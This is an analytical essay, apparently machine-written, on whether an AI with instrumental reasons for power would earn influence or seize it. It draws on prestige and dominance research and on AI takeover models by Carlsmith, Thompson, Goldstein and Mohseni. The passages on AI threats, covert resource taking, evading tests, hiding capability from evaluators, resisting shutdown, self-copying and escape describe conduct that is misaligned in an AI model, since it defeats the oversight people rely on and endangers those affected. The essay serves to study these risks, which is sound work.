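# Whether an AI with instrumental reasons to want power would earn influence or take it by force

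## Prestige and dominance, and why an AI might want influence at all

People gain rank and influence over one another mainly through prestige and dominance. Prestige is influence that others grant freely because they value someone's skill, knowledge or help, as when colleagues bring a surgeon their hardest cases and do what she advises. Dominance is influence gained by force, threat or intimidation, as when staff fall silent because a violent-tempered manager has come in. The two differ in why people follow and in what they do once they can safely stop.

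Researchers have long asked whether an advanced AI might seek power over people. In most versions of the worry, the AI wants influence only as a means to other goals, because almost any large task goes better with money, access and cooperative people. An AI with this instrumental motive could make itself so useful and trusted that people let it make more and more decisions, or it could threaten people and seize power. Some writers hold that a capable agent would have little use for force, since it could get the same things more easily by being useful. An AI that is earning influence looks very much like one that is simply doing its job, so the question matters in practice to anyone who supervises such a system.

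### Two routes to rank

The modern form of the distinction between prestige and dominance comes from the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They explain prestige through learning. People get much of their knowledge by copying others, and copying a skilled person works best at close range and over a long time. Learners therefore have a reason to praise and defer to an expert, so that they can stay near enough to watch her. Newcomers can also notice whom everyone else defers to and start there, which helps concentrate prestige on a few people. Henrich and Gil-White define dominance as force or the threat of force, which doesn't depend on this kind of learning and which people share with many other animals.

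*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) explains how each route produces compliance. A dominant person takes things, or threatens to take or withhold them, often unpredictably, and others submit to protect something they value more, such as their safety or livelihood. A prestigious person's admirers move their own opinions towards hers, and they go along with her wishes even when they still disagree, to keep her favour. The paper treats both as strategies, not types of person. A teacher who controls marks may dominate some pupils while others in the same classroom simply respect him.

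### What the studies of human groups found

Psychologists had disagreed about whether adults can gain influence through intimidation. Some argued that groups give influence only to members who seem competent and generous, so bullying should not work. Others argued that rank goes to whoever wins contests of threat and toughness, regardless of ability. Cheng and colleagues tested both claims in the same groups.

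They sorted 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first ranked 15 items, oxygen tanks and signal flares among them, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a bonus of $5 a head for a good score. Afterwards the students rated one another on dominance ("I'm afraid of him/her"), on prestige ("I respect and admire him/her") and on who had led the task. The researchers also wanted a measure of influence that did not rest on opinion, so they compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one:

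influence = −Σ | private rank of item − group rank of item |, summed over the 15 items

A score of zero means that the group ended up with exactly the list that the student had brought in.

Dominance and prestige both predicted influence. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, perceived influence correlated at 0.68 with dominance and 0.57 with prestige. The behavioural measure of influence correlated at 0.17 with each. Dominance and prestige were unrelated to each other (0.01), so how much a group feared someone did not predict how much it admired them. Liking correlated at 0.73 with prestige but not at all with dominance. Both still predicted influence when the researchers held liking constant, so liking was not the hidden cause of those links.

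Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in how influential students seemed, but only 12 per cent of the variation in how closely the group's list matched their own. The same group members rated dominance, prestige and influence, which may inflate the larger figure, although outside observers who watched the videos gave broadly similar judgements. The behavioural measure is also imperfect, because a student whose private list happened to lie near the group's average would score well without having changed anybody's mind. The dominance was mild, averaging 2.34 on a seven-point scale. The experiment is good evidence that dominance and prestige are each associated with seeming influential, and somewhat weaker evidence that each affects group decisions.

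In a companion experiment, 59 other students wore an eye tracker while they watched six 20-second clips of these discussions. After adjustment for who talked most and who sat in the middle, the students looked at a person 2.11 seconds longer for each extra point of perceived dominance and 1.94 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige.

Twenty minutes among strangers, however, is a setting that favours dominant people, because nobody has yet learned how useful they are to the group. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students in 66 project groups through a 16-week semester, with 30 per cent of the course grade at stake. The students rated one another in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16. In week 2 the earlier result held, and both prestige and dominance went with higher rank. Over the following weeks prestige continued to raise rank (an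 estimated effect of 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.66). For dominance the estimate was 0.12, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.38, which is compatible with no effect. The paper calls that result inconclusive. Higher rank also raised prestige, more strongly than prestige raised rank, but had no detectable effect on dominance.

In the study, prestige had a lasting effect on influence, but prestige itself faded faster than dominance. The statistical model estimates how fast a change in each quality wears off, on a scale where zero means the change never fades and larger negative numbers mean faster fading. Dominance came out at −0.23, rank at −0.66 and prestige at −1.07. A student who came to seem more intimidating went on seeming so, without clearly getting more say in the project. A student who rose in the group's esteem did get more say, but soon lost that esteem unless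 something renewed it. These were also groups of near-equals with no appointed boss. Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to hold up better where violence is normal, or where a formal post lets its holder punish people.

*Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma et al., 2025) studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Residents named the neighbours they considered prestigious, dominant, trustworthy or frightening. They then played three games in which they could give coins to particular neighbours, take coins from them, or pay to reduce what they had. Players knew whom their choices affected, but those neighbours did not know who had made the choices. People with prestige received more trust, friendship and gifts, and less punishment. People seen as dominant also received somewhat more friendship and gifts in three of the four communities,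 but they were more feared, distrusted and punished, and overall other players' choices left them poorer. The data come from a single period, so they do not show how long dominance lasts. Anonymity probably also affected the results, because players could punish a feared neighbour without risking retaliation.

Researchers disagree about how much dominance matters in human life. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, concluded from a broad review that it remains pervasive but that humans are unusually able to resist it. Subordinates can leave, withhold their help or form a coalition, and language and projectile weapons made it fairly easy to bring down a tyrant. The review also found that prestige can give leaders the power to harm others. An admired leader gathers followers, who can punish outsiders and the disloyal on the leader's behalf, and in larger societies esteem brings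 wealth and office, which confer the same power. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, still describe both prestige and dominance as effective in industrial and small-scale societies, but cite researchers who disagree.

This evidence cannot settle what an AI would do, because an AI has no rivals for mates and no body with which to intimidate anyone. But the people who defer to it or fear it would still have whatever habits of attention and deference these studies measured. The theory's account of followers therefore applies to AI more securely than its account of people seeking status, though it still fits imperfectly. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, the learner flatters the expert, whereas chatbots often flatter the people who consult them. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the tendency of language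 models to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy.

### Whether an AI would want influence

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that an AI would have no wish to dominate anyone. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say that the goal itself must come from somewhere else. Animals have goals such as survival because natural selection built them into their nervous systems. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also happened to serve social dominance, which is why people assume that the two belong together. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun conclude that they have no survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

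Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. This evidence suggests that the drive to dominate is tied more closely to competition for mates (the article mentions testosterone) than to intelligence. Two species are a small sample, but it seems right that a mind can be intelligent without wanting to dominate.

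The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent proponent of the view that capable AI would seek power, agrees with Zador and LeCun that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. He disagrees with them about whether an AI would want power as a means to other goals. A woman who doesn't enjoy authority may still run for the school board because she wants the crossing outside the school repaired and the board controls the budget. Influence helps with that aim and many others. The claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power, is called instrumental convergence. If it is true, the absence of an evolved drive for dominance is much less reassuring than Zador and LeCun suppose.

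A toy case shows how an agent with a goal and some ability to plan can come to prefer power without any drive for it. Suppose the agent can end up with one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and an observer has no idea which it prefers. One path leads to A, and another leads to a later choice between B and C. If every order of preference is equally likely, A is the favourite one time in three, so two times in three the agent takes the path that keeps a choice open.

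The philosopher Christian Tarsney has examined how far such reasoning goes. In Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the agent always picks the course with the highest expected value by its own lights, and the observer treats its goals as if someone had drawn them at random. The value of a position t to an agent with goals u is then

u(t) = max u(l), taken over every lottery l that the agent can reach from t

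where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers everything that another offers and more besides, no such agent will rank it lower, whatever its goals. That is the element of truth that Tarsney finds in instrumental convergence.

Real options seldom nest this way. Control of a hospital's budget and control of its patient records open up different futures, and which amounts to more power depends on what the agent is after. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, power included, can rank all the options an agent might face. Where it can't rank them, convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Convergence is a better guide for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The formula suggests this is because a position from which an agent could bring about any outcome contains all the alternatives. So the theory is least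 useful for predicting how an AI would choose between modest gains in influence, which is roughly the situation of an AI starting to earn trust.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a different objection. The fact that something would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the mathematical results offered as proof that AI systems will seek power mostly establish weaker conclusions, such as that an agent will keep its options open or avoid being shut down. They also tend to describe an agent shrewd enough to overpower humanity yet too simple to understand any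 reason against doing so, and they leave out the judgement that human designers would exercise.

These objections weaken the prediction that AI systems in general will seek power. They leave open what an AI would do if it had some instrumental reason to want influence, however common such systems turn out to be. Thorstad's example of earning a salary or robbing a bank is a small instance of this question, since the money would buy the same things either way.

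### Motive, method and result

Arguments about AI and power tend to conflate three things: what an agent wants and why (its motive), how it gets influence (its method), and how much influence it ends up with (the result). Tarsney roughly defines an artificial agent as a system that has goals in the world and beliefs about it, and that acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. An AI "wants" things in this sense, which need not imply feelings.

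An AI can gain prestige-like influence, which comes from people finding it useful, trusting it and following its advice, without seeking it. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Banovic and colleagues (2023) in which people could be led to follow the advice of confident but untrustworthy chess programs, even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one. A chess program can influence a player's decisions in this way without having any goal that concerns its standing with the player. This fits Henrich and Gil-White's theory, in which deference starts from the learner's wish for knowledge and requires no ambition in whoever the learner follows. The chess experiment also shows that people can defer to a program that lacks the knowledge it appears to have.

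AI systems that wanted no influence could still gain a good deal of it if people took their good advice. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems lack an evolved drive to dominate, and conclude that the machines will remain under human command even in the worst case. But the lack of such a drive does not rule out this transfer of influence. Whether the transfer would be bad is a separate question.

The same separation limits what anyone can learn by watching an AI behave well. A system with no interest in influence would be expected to be helpful, and so would one that wanted influence and had judged that helpfulness was the way to get it. Observers can learn more from a threat, since an agent that threatens someone is at least trying to get its way against resistance, but they still can't tell from the threat why the agent wants compliance.

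### Soft power, hard power and two other methods

Park and colleagues apply the two routes to AI and call them soft power and hard power. Soft power works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion. Their examples are AI girlfriends and boyfriends that persuade their users one at a time, religions led by AI (language models have already delivered sermons) and AI-run media campaigns. Hard power works through coercion, which means getting people to comply by making them worse off if they refuse. They list violence, threats of violence and threats of economic harm.

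Soft power is broader than prestige. A lonely man may do what a companion chatbot suggests because he is attached to it, even if he doesn't think it is an expert in anything, whereas prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense depends on some skill or knowledge that the follower hopes to draw on. The clearest AI counterpart of prestige is competent work, which is missing from the list. When an AI's code runs and its diagnoses turn out right, people give it permissions. Park and colleagues add that deception can serve both soft and hard power. It can make an adviser look better than it is or an army look larger, as Iraq tried to do with decoys and model tanks in the First Gulf War.

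Besides prestige and dominance, there are two other methods, trade and covert taking. Trade is getting something by giving something in return, on terms both sides accept. Covert taking is gaining access or resources without the owner's knowledge. All four can occur in one setting, such as a hospital where an AI maintains the computers and could do its work better with more processing time.

| Method | What the AI does | Why the hospital does not stop it |
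|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Fixes faults so reliably that managers let it set its own budget | They value its judgement |
| Dominance | Threatens to lock the patient records unless it gets the time | They fear the cost of refusal |
| Trade | Offers to take over the staff rota in exchange for the time | They want what it offers |
| Covert taking | Runs its own jobs at night under a borrowed password | They do not know |

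The categories overlap more than the table shows. Prestige is already partly a bargain, because learners give deference in return for access. Trade differs in that its terms are limited. Someone who buys a forecast owes the forecaster a fee and has no reason to heed her views on anything else, while an admirer may follow her well beyond the subject she knows about.

The difference between trade and coercion depends on how much the other party would be harmed without the deal. A supplier who will not work without payment is trading if the customer can go elsewhere. The same refusal comes much closer to a threat if the customer is a hospital whose wards would close without the service, and Cheng and colleagues count threats to withhold resources as a form of dominance. An AI supplying the hospital could in principle move from trade to coercion without changing its conduct, if the hospital's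 alternatives disappeared.

Covert taking has a precedent in very simple programs. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in simulated evolution in which the researcher measured how fast digital organisms reproduced and removed any that bred too quickly. The surviving variants bred slowly during the test and quickly at other times. They kept their extra offspring without prestige or dominance, only because the test didn't detect them. While it goes undetected, covert taking also avoids the costs that Colombian villagers imposed on their dominant neighbours.

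## When earning influence pays better than taking it

In Thorstad's example of the salary and the bank robbery, an agent that cared only about the money would choose by comparing how much each option brings in, how likely it is to work, and what happens if it fails. An AI with an instrumental motive for influence could compare earning it with taking it in the same way. Writers who compare these options mostly consider the extreme case of an AI trying to take over the world, and they mostly treat trade as the peaceful alternative. Trade is narrower than prestige, since admirers give more than a contract requires, so these comparisons may understate what an AI could gain by being useful.

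### What the agent weighs up

The philosopher Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares an agent's favourite takeover plan with its best peaceful alternative, meaning what it can expect to achieve without force, theft or deception. (His own term is the "best benign alternative".) The result depends on how much the agent likes that alternative, and on how much it would value the world it controlled after a successful takeover, which Carlsmith calls ambition. It also depends on how strongly the agent objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing, which he calls inhibition. Finally, the agent has to consider its chance of success and how bad a failed attempt would be. As a rough expected value, takeover is the better choice only if

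p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > B

where p is the chance of success, A the value of success, I the weight of the inhibitions, F the value of failure (usually negative) and B the value of the best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith gives no such formula, and he does not assume that an agent's objections to the means simply subtract from its liking for the end.

Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, and if she succeeded she would have to live abroad under another name. Suppose, for illustration, that she values the money in those circumstances at 100, her moral objections at −20, failure at −60 and her present job at 30. The theft is then worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, which is less than her job, so she stays. If she were 95 per cent sure of success, the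 theft would be worth 73, and she would choose it over her job.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI catastrophe depend heavily on takeover being easy. An AI that is nearly certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many routes to success, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Even a slight preference for being in control is then enough to make it choose takeover. He cites Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists.

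When takeover is hard, the details of the agent's goals matter much more, as does the condition of what it would take over. Someone might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but decline to conquer it if conquest would leave it a nuclear wasteland. Carlsmith also applies the framework to smaller acts by an AI, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself to outside computers. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over the world might have a good chance of succeeding at one of these, so the case for peaceful behaviour has to hold separately for each kind of power-seeking.

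### Trade, theft and punishment

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models the choice between earning and taking as a small game. A superintelligent AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it.

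The AI gets S from unpunished theft, E from trade and −P from punished theft. Punishment might mean taking back the zinc, fining the AI or limiting its electricity. Thompson assumes S > E > −P, since stealing saves the AI the price of the zinc, but being punished leaves it worse off than if it had paid.

People lose H if they let a theft pass and C if they punish it. Thompson works backwards from their decision. If C is smaller than H, people will punish a theft, and the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If C is larger than H, people will let the theft pass, so the AI steals. An AI with no concern for people would therefore obey the law whenever obeying served its goals best. It would also steal anything too small to be worth punishing, so the model offers less reassurance about petty theft than about catastrophe.

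People in this game always notice a theft. A real thief may escape, so it helps to add a probability q that people catch and punish the AI. This extension and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Thompson. Theft now brings S with probability 1 − q and −P with probability q. It pays only if

(1 − q)S − qP > E, which means q < (S − E) / (S + P)

With S = 100, E = 40 and P = 80, the threshold is 60/180, or one third. An AI would steal at a 30 per cent risk of punishment but trade at 40 per cent.

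| Change from the starting case | S | E | P | Theft pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| The AI can take and use more | 300 | 40 | 80 | 68% |
| Its honest work earns more | 100 | 80 | 80 | 11% |
| Punishment hurts it less | 100 | 40 | 10 | 55% |
| It can earn nothing honestly | 100 | 0 | 80 | 56% |

Greater capability would probably raise S, because a more capable AI could take more and do more with it. It might lower P, since an AI with hidden copies and reserves would lose less when people punished it. Both changes make theft worthwhile at higher levels of risk. Capability should also raise E, because better work earns more, and a higher E favours trade. If S and E both triple while P stays at 80, the threshold rises to 47 per cent, because the penalty is now small compared with S and E. A more capable AI would also be harder to catch, so q would fall.

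A more capable AI tends to have more reason to steal, unless honest earnings grow faster than the gains from stealing or people get much better at catching thieves. A trusted AI has more future business to lose, but people may watch it less closely.

### When nobody can punish the AI

Thompson then asks what might still restrain an AI that has become too strong for any human government to punish. In his first extension, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move part of their zinc production between territories. The local AI can steal everything, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. If it steals, they leave for good and its later income falls.

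Write T for the income from skimming and s for what the AI gets each period after people have left. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E. The AI also discounts the future: it values income in the next period at a fraction δ of the same income now. It does better by skimming if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by holding back, and the left-hand side is the later loss it avoids. With illustrative values of S = 100, T = 70 and s = 50, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.6.

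The second extension assumes a single dominant AI and people who cannot leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory rulers. A ruler who expects to stay in power benefits from the country's future output, and people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more. The AI therefore taxes people instead of taking everything they have, provided that it satisfies the same inequality. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. That may be true of a secure ruler, but an AI that expects a newer model to replace it within a year would have much less reason to wait.

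The third extension removes the long-term interest too. The AI has only one chance to take from people, as it might if many AIs had weak claims on the same zinc. People respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, which it will do if βE ≥ I, where β is its discount factor for the wait and I is what it would get by ignoring people and doing something else. Thompson adapts this from work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, who faced producers with the same power to withhold future goods.

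Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Great strength and indifference to people therefore do not automatically lead to ruin. The results for earned influence are less encouraging, because the AI never trades when it faces rivals or rules alone. It gains more by skimming or taxing than by buying, though it does learn to restrain its use of force. Advance payment produces real trade, but only if people are willing to live at subsistence until the AI gives in.

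All three extensions also assume that the AI needs people to produce the zinc. An AI with its own mining machines could take the mine.

### The case for accumulating power lawfully

Replying to Carlsmith in the comments on his post, Matthew Barnett argues that the peaceful alternative could be very good even for an AI whose values people do not share. Such an AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the proceeds on whatever it wanted. If it wanted paperclips, it could buy an enormous number of them without a war.

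Conquest uses up resources and gives everyone else a reason to fight back, including other AIs whose plans it would upset, even if those AIs don't care about people. Someone might discover the plot early, and an AI that lost the war might be shut down. Barnett's argument doesn't assume that AIs are weak or kind. He also doubts that they would all join one side, and thinks future wars would more likely be fought between coalitions that each include humans and AIs.

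Barnett adds that if the usual argument for takeover were right, and powerful agents with different values had a general reason to conquer one another, there should have been far more attempts at conquest than there have been. Almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* replies directly to this appeal to human behaviour, arguing that it offers little reassurance. It argues that a unified human actor that was strong enough and cared nothing for others might well try to take control of humanity, and that the outcome is hard to predict if the actor is divided or cares somewhat. The paper also concedes that much depends on whether AI systems would act together.

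Erich Grunewald offered the Neanderthals as a historical counterexample. They died out, largely because of human activity, even though they could fight back, *Homo sapiens* also suffered losses from violence, and no single human was in charge. Barnett accepted that a more capable population sometimes displaces another, but denied that this happens by default unless the two share values. One extinction cannot settle how often displacement occurs, but it does show that the losses violence causes, on which much of Barnett's argument depends, do not guarantee peace. Grunewald also noted that displacement need not begin with a planned war, since a fast-growing population of AIs could compete with people for land and energy.

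Barnett's alternative also requires a legal system that lets AIs own things. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses unaligned AI agents that are too weak to take over the world and whose human controllers could modify or shut them down at any time. Such agents have little to gain from staying peaceful, so they could be expected to seek autonomy, by escaping if necessary. In the threshold example, an AI with no honest earnings has an E of 0 instead of 40, and theft is the better option up to a 56 per cent risk of punishment. If the AI expects the same fate whether it behaves well or is caught stealing, then E equals −P, and theft is the better option at any risk short of certainty.

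Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then build up a long series of small exchanges, each giving both sides a reason to continue. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should own the computing resources it runs on and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It argues that an AI with a secure existence would have little reason to risk a violent takeover.

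Such rights would give an AI more to gain from acting peacefully, but they could also help it prepare for a later attack. *Against Coercion* responds that humans and law-abiding AIs would share an interest in stopping a rogue AI. This argument holds as long as the law-abiding AIs are strong enough to stop the rogue and do not expect to gain more by joining the attack.

### Whether dominance is a crude device

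John Wentworth, in *Three Notions of “Power”*, suggests that highly capable agents would make little use of dominance. He distinguishes three kinds of power, including dominance and bargaining power, and gives a historical example of each. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance without much bargaining power. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and displays of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more. After Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, Kevin Systrom, who had co-founded it, had bargaining power but little dominance. He presumably became very rich, but the company had only 13 employees for him to command.

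Wentworth's remaining kind of power is getting what one wants. In 1774 a farmer named Benjamin Jesty gave his wife and children cowpox to protect them from smallpox, two decades before Edward Jenner popularised the method. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that year. Jesty succeeded because he had worked out how to prevent the disease, which the king could not do with all his wealth and authority.

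Wentworth regards dominance as a simple evolved device that spares animals dangerous fights, because each one learns whom to back down from. He thinks people picture an AI takeover as a display of mastery because they have strong instincts about dominance, but that it is a poor way to coordinate complicated work. A hierarchy depends on the attention of the person at the top, whereas participants in a market can learn from prices what others need and profit by supplying it. He therefore expects more capable agents to prefer bargaining or solving their problems directly.

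One commenter objected that defence, law, taxes and public spending all depend on dominance, since a property right is worth little if nobody will stop a thief. The commenter defined dominance as the credible ability and willingness to make particular agents worse off, and saw bowing to an emperor as only a sign of it. Wentworth answered that small groups often manage with reputation alone, and that even where a government needs a monopoly on violence, it can protect property and contracts and leave the rest to the market. He also argued that autocracies fall behind market economies in industry and, before long, in military strength.

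Much of the disagreement comes from the word "dominance". If it means influence gained by force or threat, as Henrich and Gil-White use it, then courts and tax offices rely on it every day. Wentworth means something closer to a ranking in which inferiors submit to superiors. His argument makes it doubtful that an AI would care about submission for its own sake, but it does not show that an AI would have no use for force. An AI could use force without wanting anyone's obedience. Another commenter imagined one building factories on the sea floor and releasing a lethal disease when governments attacked it, much as a person sprays a wasps' nest.

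### Whether people would stay worth trading with

The arguments for peaceful trade assume that people have something to sell. *AGI & War* argues that powerful countries now trade with weaker ones for this reason. The United States could perhaps conquer Mexico, but most of what is valuable there comes from the work of Mexicans, which is easier to buy than to seize. If AI could do that work, human wages would fall to the cost of running the AI. People would then live off their property, and a conqueror can take land and minerals much more easily than skills.

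This would change Thompson's calculation, in which a thief loses future income because its victims produce less. If machines can take over production, the AI keeps earning after the theft, so its later income, s, rises. In the illustrative numbers, once s passes 70, it is more than the AI could get by skimming or taxing. Stealing then earns the AI more both now and later, so patience no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

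Technologically stronger peoples have sometimes conquered what they could have bought. Europeans in the sixteenth-century Americas could get large tracts of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, but they often took land by force. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since language barriers made bargaining harder than it would be between people and an AI that speaks their languages.

Economists' standard answer to the claim that the strong have no use for the weak is comparative advantage. Even an AI that does everything better than people has limited computing power, and Thompson suggests that it might do better to spend that power on interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to people. This explains why an AI might want some human work, but it doesn't show that the work would be worth the land and energy people need, which could run more AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, who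 defends the argument from comparative advantage, allows for this exception, according to Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026).

Mohseni works out how much people would have to offer. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without people. Their cooperation is then worth 1 − θ to the AI. People may also be able to impose costs on it if bargaining breaks down, and γ is that cost as a fraction of the AI's full output. If x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI, an indifferent AI will prefer a bargain that gives them more than this only if

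x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need a quarter of all resources and the AI could manage 90 per cent of its output alone. Their help is then worth 10 per cent of its output, so earning influence leaves the AI better off than taking it only if people can impose losses of more than 15 per cent. The AI's overall capability does not appear in the formula. If an AI becomes ten times as productive but still needs people for the same fraction of its work, their help becomes ten times as valuable. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that more capable AI will need people less and that the losses people can impose will shrink relative to its output.

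Competition has limited benefits for people. Rival AIs would bid for human help, but none would offer more than 1 − θ, the full value of that help. People would also compete with one another. If several groups could supply the same chips or labour, they would undercut one another until each earned no more than it would without a deal. A group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere is in a strong bargaining position.

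Comparisons with animals partly support both sides. People don't trade with ants, which may be because ants are too weak to matter or because nobody can reach an agreement with them. A householder might give ants sugar to stay out of the kitchen if they could understand the offer and keep to it. People can understand an offer from an AI, so this obstacle is much smaller. But communication doesn't help if one side has nothing to offer. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

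The end of trade would not necessarily lead to conquest. Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this where the AI can get everything it wants without using anything people own. The danger comes from an AI with open-ended goals, which could always use more land and energy. A peaceful bargain with such an AI might leave people worse off than they are now, even if the AI preferred it to war.

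### Why costly conflict can still happen

Two sides can end up fighting even when both would do better by making a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein explains this with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed for conflicts between states. He applies it to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He sets aside much stronger AIs because they would have no need to bargain with people.

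The two sides want shares of a pot worth 1. If they fight, the winner gets the whole pot, minus a fraction d that the fighting destroys. If side A wins with probability p, A can expect p(1 − d) from war and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side can expect 0.4. That adds up to only 0.8, so any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both. A division that both prefer to war exists whatever the odds, as long as both sides agree on what the odds are and can trust each other to keep the deal.

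The AI and people may disagree about the odds. Suppose the AI puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put theirs at 60 per cent. The AI then wants at least 0.56 of the pot and people want at least 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between humans and AIs. Test scores don't convert into chances of victory, there has never been such a war to learn from, and weapons that work on people may not work on machines. Some human leaders may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but docile, and so overrate their own chances.

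Each side has reasons to mislead the other about its strength, so showing that strength is not an easy solution. In a conflict, both may bluff, and an AI may also pretend to be weaker than it is. Mohseni considers a case in which highly capable AIs are fairly rare and people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs expect to lose less by hiding their ability than they would gain by continuing to run, they all hide it, including those that care about people. Evaluations then don't show whether an AI is highly capable, which is what people most need to know before they bargain.

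Even with perfect information, a side that is growing stronger may be unable to make a believable promise. In another example with illustrative numbers, people and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who controls both. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning now and none later, and war destroys a fifth of each pot. Fighting now is worth 0.72 per period to people, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI might give them the whole first pot. In the second period, however, it could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.2. People attack because waiting is worth at most 1.2 to them, which is less than 1.44.

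The AI might sincerely promise to share more later, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was strong enough to break it. It might also foresee the attack and strike first. Goldstein compares this with Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which aimed to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous. So an AI that prefers peaceful trade to conquest could still end up at war because people fear what it will prefer later.

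A binding promise would remove the problem, but some of the most important bargains would themselves change the balance of power. In Goldstein's examples, an AI that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later negotiation, and so are people who grant an AI the right to improve itself. Mohseni argues that a device for binding an AI to future terms would be most likely to work if people built it while they still had leverage. Even then, the AI might later learn how to get around it.

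A war between humans and AIs might also be harder to limit than a war between states. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side gets nothing if it holds back and the other doesn't, so each needs some assurance that the other will hold back too. Human armies can set limits using shared markers such as borders, cities and the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no territory or civilians of its own, which leaves fewer obvious limits for the two sides to observe.

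Readers of a shorter version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither humans nor AIs would form a single side. Goldstein replied that the bargaining model needs only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader doubted that AI would spend long at a roughly human level of power. If so, the model would apply only briefly, but power would also shift faster. In Goldstein's account, fast shifts make a preventive attack more likely because the weakening side has less time to find allies or negotiate.

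## How competence turns into deference

In the comparisons of earning and taking influence, the rewards of useful work are a given, such as the E in Thompson's game. But those rewards depend on how people respond to good help, and especially on whether they begin to defer to the AI, adopting its judgement in place of their own. Psychologists have studied how deference develops between people, and several recent experiments measure how readily people defer to chatbots.

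### People follow those whom others follow

Henrich and Gil-White described newcomers' habit of deferring to whoever already has followers. The habit reinforces itself, because every new follower makes the leader look more worth following. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how strong this feedback is in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*.

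They began with a simulation of 400 individuals, each holding a belief that made no difference to its welfare. In each round an individual either invented a new belief or chose someone to copy. An individual gained prestige whenever others copied it, and gradually lost that prestige when they stopped. In the full model, distance between individuals weakens their influence on one another. Leaving distance out, the weight that an observer gives to a candidate is

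weight = (1 + P)^s

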